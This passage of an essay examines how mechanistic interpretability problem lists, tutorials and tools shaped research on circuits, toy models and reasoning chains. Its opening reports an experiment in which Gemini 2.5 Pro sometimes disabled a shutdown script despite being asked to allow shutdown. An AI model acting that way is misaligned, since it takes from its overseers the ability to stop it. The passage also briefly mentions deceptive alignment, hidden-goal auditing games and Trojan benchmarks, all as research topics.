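These problems involve much larger models, but some need less equipment. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they reworded the prompt to give shutdown priority, it always complied. They didn't look at its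 activations, so a beginner with ordinary access to the model could have run the same experiment.

### The case for full reverse engineering

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied the same month, speaking only for himself. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can give a misleading picture, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Gao also argues that future AI will probably look very different from today's models, and that a researcher who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

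Gao thinks progress on full understanding is measurable too. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and it leaves out the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their circuits pass a slightly stricter test. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the team trained new models designed to have simple circuits. Gao also points out that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests. This leaves plenty of room for progress, but it also means those tests can't show which method is better, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

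One commenter doubted that the goal was attainable, because AI models absorb much of the world's detail and no person could hold all of it. Even rough answers are hard to trust, the commenter argued, because models have backup heads and heads that push against the right answer. If Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable, the commenter couldn't see how the ambitious approach differed from the pragmatic one. Another commenter wanted to return to one-layer models and understand them completely before moving on to two layers and then four. That would revive work on the toy language models of the 2022 list, the category in which the spreadsheet records no finished work.

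Another worry is that proxy tasks will crowd out understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when interpretability has to compete with methods that need fewer resources, the work that survives is whatever performs best in the comparison, whether or not it explains anything. In the shutdown experiment, for example, the team stopped when the new prompt worked, so it didn't find out how the model weighs conflicting instructions. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

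### From a direction to a project

Reasoning models illustrate how a direction differs from a numbered problem. These models generate a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. In the IOI experiments, researchers could explain a one-word answer by studying a single pass through the network. A reasoning model runs a new pass for every token, samples the token partly at random, and uses it as input to every later pass. If a researcher changes one head's output near the start, the model may generate an entirely different text, with no matching positions to compare.

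One question in Nanda's February 2025 research direction is whether a model that finds the key idea in a hard maths problem was making steady progress towards it, or whether each line was another random attempt. He suggested studying a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) on standard maths questions, though he warned that these might be too easy.

One way to begin is to keep the first $k$ sentences of a chain, let the model write the rest many times, and count how often it gets the right answer. The importance of sentence $k$ is then

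$$I_k = P(\text{right} \mid s_1, \dots, s_k) - P(\text{right} \mid s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})$$

Suppose the model is right in 40 of 100 attempts without the sentence and 75 of 100 with it. The sentence's importance is then 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.065, so the effect is clear, though a difference of 0.05 would not be. For a chain of 50 sentences, the newcomer needs about 5,100 attempts, which is feasible with a small model.

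The probability of a right answer should climb over many sentences if the model was making steady progress, but stay about level and then jump if it reached the answer by chance. Across all the chains a model writes, the importance scores average zero, because the probability before a sentence is already the average over everything the model might write next. A newcomer who looks only at chains that ended in the right answer will therefore see the probability rise on average under either hypothesis, so only the shape of the rise is informative. An essential sentence can also score near zero if the model almost always writes that step, because the model will write it again after a deletion.

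Google DeepMind describes two projects of this kind that its team supervised, thought anchors and thought branches. Both use resampling to find the sentences that matter most, which researchers can then study with older tools. The question behind thought anchors was still open in February, but by September one of Nanda's suggested starter projects was to extend that work.

The acronym problem on the 2022 list specifies the model, the behaviour and roughly what an answer looks like. In this direction, the newcomer has to choose the questions, decide what counts as progress, and work out which patterns would appear under both hypotheses. The answer may also differ from one maths problem to the next. A mentor can help with these decisions as they come up, which is difficult to do in a list.

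### New lists and puzzles

The format of the 2022 list spread to other subjects even as Nanda moved away from it. "100+ concrete projects and open problems in evals", published in March 2025, covers evaluations, or tests of what AI models can do and how they behave. Somebody has also made a "List of lists" of these collections. "Open problems in mechanistic interpretability of biological models" is a numbered list for models trained on data such as genes and proteins. One of its problems is to estimate how confident researchers should be in the name they give a feature. If a feature matches nothing in the databases, it may represent new biology, the databases may be incomplete, or the interpretation may have failed.

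Small algorithmic problems with starter code also continued to appear. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers monthly toy models, each with a notebook and trained weights. One model counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. Another finds the largest number in a list, much like a beginner's problem from 2022. In a harder version, every number has two digits and each digit is a separate token, so a head can't simply attend to the largest token, because 39 is smaller than 41 but contains a larger digit. The puzzles paused for the summer of 2026 and were due to resume in September.

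A harder collection of problems came out of the argument over full reverse engineering. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest model that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had also put substantial effort into a model with 432 parameters, without success. ARC argues that understanding models with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions. One reader commented that ARC had "successfully nerd-sniped" them into working on a model, so publishing open problems still recruits people at least occasionally.

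These models are smaller than anything on the 2022 list, but the standard for an answer is much higher. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk about the same models, proposed a target: estimate the model's loss from its weights, without running it on sample inputs, and do so at least as accurately as sampling would for the same amount of computation. If the loss varies between inputs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $n$ random inputs has a typical error of

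$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 inputs, the error is 0.01. An explanation would have to be as accurate with no more computation than those 10,000 runs. Unlike the proofs about the maximum of a list, it wouldn't have to allow for the worst case. This target gives newcomers a definite test of whether they have finished, which the 2022 list didn't, but Hilton reported that the target can be surprisingly hard to meet.

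### What AI agents change

AI agents can now do much of the work on the easier listed problems, a change that was under way by 2025. Nanda wrote in his guide that the researchers he mentored early that year were much better than those he had mentored six months earlier. He attributed a good part of the improvement to better AI models, which he found especially useful for coding.

Many A and B problems consist mostly of short coding tasks. To explain how a small transformer picks the larger of two numbers, for example, someone has to train it, read its weights and test it on every pair. Nanda's estimates of days or weeks were for people still learning the tools. An agent already able to use them can attempt such a problem in hours.

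Agents have also started doing interpretability research directly. Nanda wrote in the same guide that one of his MATS researchers had built a working agent in a day, using GPT-5, to find differences between two models. He added that basic agents could already solve auditing games, in which the player must discover a goal hidden in a model.

Beginners also had access to good AI models. Nanda recommended a $20-a-month subscription to anyone who could afford one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was free, to anyone who couldn't.

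A solved problem is less valuable to the field when anyone with an agent can produce a plausible solution. What a person learns from solving it depends on how they use the agent. Nanda recommends AI for most research code, but he tells people working through tutorials to write the code themselves and ask for help only when stuck. Someone who lets an agent do everything misses the practice in writing and debugging experiments that Nanda's small projects are meant to give.

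Newcomers can still practise checking explanations, and small models suit this well. A newcomer could have an agent explain the two-number model, then check the explanation's predictions against the model's answers and find out why any don't match. Nanda already allowed for this division of labour in his 2025 application round. He encouraged applicants to use AI for coding and writing, and judged them on whether they had chosen an interesting problem, doubted their own results and taught him something new.

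## Did the lists steer the field's effort?

The claim that problem lists steered mechanistic interpretability can mean that they brought more people into the field, moved those people towards certain problems, or made the field better or worse. Each meaning needs different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

### Did the lists bring people in?

Lawrence Chan, who worked on the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, argued in 2023 that the lists did steer the field's effort. In a post about nine projects he would take on if he had time, he wrote that a key reason for mechanistic interpretability's popularity was "an abundance of concrete project ideas and intro material" from Nanda, Callum McDougall and others. Many other areas of AI safety had nothing similar. For example, there wasn't really a list of project ideas for evaluating AI capabilities or for studying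 deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

Chan based his argument on his own observation and gave no data. He spent about eight hours on the whole post and warned readers that he was likely wrong about many facts. He knew the field well, but as an insider. He had helped write up the research on modular addition, and Nanda thanks him for feedback in the introduction to the 2022 list. He also credits project ideas and teaching materials together, so his argument doesn't show how much the lists contributed beyond the tutorials.

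His comparison with other areas is still useful for assessing a rival explanation, that the boom in language models drove interest in interpretability. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, and attributes the demand to that boom. Greater reliance on these models does increase the pressure to understand them. But the boom should also have increased interest in evaluations and deceptive alignment, so it can't by itself explain why newcomers to AI safety would prefer interpretability.

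The ease of the experiments might explain both why beginners entered the field and why it has problem lists. A field where beginners can get results from small public models will attract them, and someone can easily write 200 small problems for it. Deceptive alignment is harder to break into two-week projects. A list may therefore be partly a sign that a field was already accessible.

Newcomers did prefer interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) reported in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that 14 of the 16 final projects at the June 2023 ARENA course were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other events. However, the first of those hackathons predated the 2022 list and received more entries than the next one, which means much of the interest came before the list.

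People who replied to Segerie's post had other explanations. One, who had run ARENA's latest round, said participants chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around researchers doing interesting work in it. Another suspected that a few organisations and individuals had an outsized influence on where newcomers went. A third thought interpretability was almost the only area where junior researchers could do productive work.

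Few first-hand accounts mention a list. Jain gives the clearest one, crediting the 2022 list with his question about features of unequal rarity. In the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, one person wrote that they wanted to study Othello-GPT for a bachelor's thesis, and another that they were attempting the problem on closing brackets as a project for an introductory BlueDot course on AI safety. By contrast, a commenter on Segerie's post who had been thinking seriously about interpretability since mid-2023 named as their two main early influences the writings of Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, and a podcast with Nanda.

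Jain already wanted to get into interpretability, and the two students already needed a project. The list gave them something to work on after they had decided to do research. That may still have kept some of them in the field. Chan thought too few people who trained in AI safety went on to research jobs. He mainly blamed a shortage of mentors, but he thought the lack of projects that junior people could do independently made the problem worse.

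Researchers could now turn Chan's comparison into a proper test. A list of more than 100 evaluations projects came out in March 2025, so they could compare the change in the number of newcomers to evaluations after that date with the change in an area that still has no list.

### Did newcomers work on the listed problems?

The work that people logged against the 2022 list is concentrated on short tasks with known answers, as one would expect if newcomers followed Nanda's grades. But the tracking spreadsheet is incomplete, and seeing whether the list affected the wider field requires looking at what is studied by researchers who may never have opened the list.

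Some of the listed tasks did spread to later research. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research by running the experiments as well as reading the write-up. Its set of findings to replicate includes the acronym circuit, which matches problem 2.4, and the pronoun circuit from the January 2023 weekend hackathon, which matches problem 2.12. It also includes a finding on attention heads that prevent a model from repeating a token. This is close to problem 2.23, on what negative name mover heads do outside the IOI task.

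The same set also includes two tasks without their own entries among the list's circuit problems. In one, GPT-2 Small has to complete a date range with a year later than the first. In the other, a model predicts the names of a function's arguments in its documentation. These tasks spread about as widely as acronyms did, so a task evidently didn't need its own entry on the list to become popular. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) uses both, along with IOI and acronyms.

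The four tasks all have published circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compares circuits that different methods recover, so it needs reference circuits to compare them with. A researcher testing a new method has good reason to choose a task that others have already explained, and each new paper on the task strengthens that reason. Apollo Research's 2024 list follows the same pattern. It recommends newer methods but still calls GPT-2 "a classic candidate" for one project and suggests IOI and the year task for another.

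The habit of using GPT-2 Small is older than the 2022 list. Wang and colleagues posted their IOI paper in November 2022, when GPT-2 Small was a fairly ambitious choice. They wrote that most earlier work had either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger models only broadly. They presented their circuit as evidence that researchers could understand large models. Nanda's list followed a few weeks later and has 11 problems that extend their paper. It may have reinforced the existing interest in GPT-2 Small.

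Other researchers have since moved to larger models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies character counting in 12 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with two to nine billion parameters. *MIB* includes GPT-2 Small because researchers have studied it so much, but also tests three newer models and warns that GPT-2 Small may work in qualitatively different ways from larger models.

These examples don't show how common each choice is, and nobody seems to have counted which models and tasks mechanistic interpretability papers use. Recent surveys group papers by other features. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), for instance, sorts them by the part of the network they study and the methods they use to find it and to change the model's behaviour.

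The nearest thing to a count comes from linguistics. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntactic knowledge in transformers, published up to July 2025, and classes 140 of them as mechanistic in a broad sense. Google's 2018 model BERT accounts for 30% of the 3,074 results, and BERT and its variants account for 58%. Graichen and colleagues attribute this to BERT's early availability, good performance and suitability for many questions.

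Researchers can concentrate on one model because it came early and worked well, even without a problem list. GPT-2 Small had both advantages, so its repeated appearance in interpretability papers is weak evidence that Nanda's list had an effect.

The field's largest change of direction is also evidence against the lists having had a strong effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a long survey from November, traces a path from induction heads, IOI and arithmetic in toy models to sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. The 2022 list covers the early subjects, but work on two of them had already been published, and the list doesn't mention sparse autoencoders. The survey's choice of examples also partly reflects Barez's own research, since the work on integer addition it cites is by Barez and Quirke.

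Whole categories of the list, such as toy language models and image models, have no finished work on record. If the list had strongly steered newcomers, some of them should have worked on these categories. The list most likely had a smaller effect, helping some beginners choose among tasks that were already easy to start.

### Separating the list from its author

Even a close match between the list and later work would be hard to attribute to the list, because Nanda also wrote the main software library, the demonstration notebooks and the beginners' guides. He also judged hackathon entries and mentored many of the people who went on to publish. Someone who explained a circuit in GPT-2 Small in 2023 might have got the idea from any of these.

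The TransformerLens library could have had a large effect by itself, because it makes some experiments much easier than others, whether or not anyone has listed them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call it a key practical tool. Researchers can also use it on larger models, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* did for every experiment on its larger ones.

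The supply of models also affects what researchers study. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that, with some exceptions, the available models reflect particular research or commercial interests and were not released as a representative sample. When a company publishes a capable small model, researchers will study it with or without a list.

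One way to separate these influences is to compare listed problems with similar unlisted ones. Let $L$ be the average number of papers per listed problem and $U$ the average for unlisted problems of about the same difficulty, on the same models. The estimated effect of listing a problem is

$$(L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the average number of papers per listed problem rose from 0.1 before December 2022 to 0.5 afterwards, and the average per unlisted problem rose from 0.1 to 0.4. Listing would then account for 0.1 of the 0.4 rise for listed problems, or a quarter. The library, the tutorials and the language-model boom should raise both averages, so subtracting the unlisted rise from the listed one removes most of their influence.

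Comparing dates without the unlisted group would be misleading. For example, Graichen and colleagues found that probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of probing, and they think the critique may have contributed. But researchers were also moving from BERT-like models to GPT-like ones in that period, which would also have reduced the number.

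The comparison has its own weakness, because Nanda listed problems he expected beginners to make progress on, and these might have attracted more work anyway. He may also have suggested the same problems to people he mentored, so a careful study would analyse their papers separately. The study would also require searching a large literature for both groups of problems. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system for interpretability research that draws on a large knowledge graph of the field, and such a database could make the search practical.

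Someone compiling a future list could avoid the selection problem by writing 300 problems, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private for a year. If people then worked on 15% of the published problems and 5% of the private ones, the ten-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The list writer would need to look for work on both halves in the same way, because a public tracking sheet would record only the published half.

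The survey by Barez and colleagues comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings, but its open problems are broad questions, such as when mechanistic understanding is necessary at all. Following what readers do with it would be another way to measure the effect of code without a list. If newcomers mostly extend the examples in the notebooks, that would suggest working code influences their choices more than a list of questions does.

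### Was the effect good or bad?

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, criticised the field's reliance on small problems in a twelve-post series called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. Like Chan, he had given Nanda feedback on the 2022 list. He aimed his criticism at research published by experienced people, but it also applies to many of the problems Nanda offered to beginners.

Casper treats explaining a network's mechanism as writing a program that does what the network does. For a toy task such as finding the larger of two numbers, a person can easily think of candidate programs and check which one the network uses. But people train neural networks precisely for tasks that nobody knows how to program. Toy tasks therefore remove the hard part of explaining a real model, which is thinking of the right hypothesis. In a comment on *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability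 Research*, he compared working on such tasks to writing simple search algorithms by hand as part of a project to make computers write programs. Elsewhere he complained of "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems".

He also objected that researchers rarely explained how they had chosen their tasks. If someone tries ten behaviours and publishes the one with a neat circuit, readers will think neat circuits are more common than they are. The 2022 list has the same bias by design, since Nanda chose problems that looked tractable.

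The modular addition network is a partial counterexample because its method, based on rotations, is not one most people would have written down. Even a toy task can therefore require a hypothesis that isn't obvious. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended that work to a wider class of mathematical operations and, unexpectedly, managed to list every possible solution. Nobody could list every solution for a task like judging whether a request is harmful, which is Casper's point.

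According to the same paper, the dispute depends on whether different networks tend to arrive at the same solutions. If they do, a finding in one small model may apply to the larger models that people care about. If they don't, the field "may be wasting substantial effort" on small models and should study the important ones directly or build tools to automate the work. The paper noted that nobody had tested this systematically.

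Later work found counterparts of GPT-2 Small's successor head in much larger models, but also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add numbers the way toy transformers do. Studying small models seems to be a good way to discover types of components, but a poor way to learn how a large model performs a whole task.

A reader of Casper's post replied that in many cases in science, solving toy problems led to theories that helped with real ones. Casper accepted this, but wrote that toy work should eventually produce tools that engineers prefer to the alternatives, and he saw no clear trend in that direction. He wanted exploratory work to continue, but not as most of what the field did. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), he described his alternative, a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a network. *Assessing skeptical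 views of interpretability research*, which defends the field, also recommends analysing "problems that really matter" instead of only toy ones.

Segerie was more worried about how people spent their time. He taught at bootcamps for newcomers to AI safety and admitted directing too many students to interpretability. He called it a "honeypot" that was very good at attracting technical people, most of whom he thought would do more good in another area. The IOI circuit was one of his examples. Explaining it fully would take a three-hour video, and it accounts only for why GPT-2 Small ranks "Mary" above "John", not for why those names are candidates at all. He couldn't see how such a result would help anyone detect a deceptive model.

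He also said that the interpretability places at MATS were among the most competitive, and that newcomers worked hard to get one, were turned down and lost motivation. A list of problems can increase the number of applicants without increasing the number of mentors.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed with Segerie's reasoning. He argued that demanding a specific use for interpretability was the wrong test, because nobody could have named the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any research. Ngo did concede, based on the figures on junior researchers' projects, that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

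Practice problems can be defended as training. One commenter on Segerie's post guessed that even if interpretability were useless, its endless puzzles would help people improve at technical machine learning. The person who had run ARENA said that its final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that nobody expected them to advance AI safety. Nanda recommended his algorithmic problems mainly as a place to start and practise. Criticising those problems for revealing little about large models therefore misses their stated purpose, though someone could still spend a year on them.

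Small problems also let researchers test their methods. A method that fails on a network whose workings are known shouldn't be trusted on less understood ones. This defence is strongest for networks built to follow a given program, which *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* also uses. It is weaker for IOI and acronyms, where the reference is an earlier team's incomplete explanation, so a new method that disagrees with the published IOI circuit may be right.

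Work on the listed problems probably took up little of the field's time. Even if each of the 17 problems with linked work in the spreadsheet had taken one person two months, the total would be under three years of one person's time. Many attempts went unrecorded, so the true total could be several times higher, but it would still be modest for a whole field. Any larger effect, good or bad, would have to come from people who chose a career because of the lists, and there are too few first-hand accounts to tell how many did.

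Segerie later wrote that some of his claims had become incorrect and that he had grown more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but he still stood by his view of what the community should prioritise. Casper and Nanda both co-wrote the 2025 review with Sharkey and colleagues, and their complaint in it about "streetlight interpretability" is close to Casper's own. By the end of that year, Nanda's team had grown wary of small models too.
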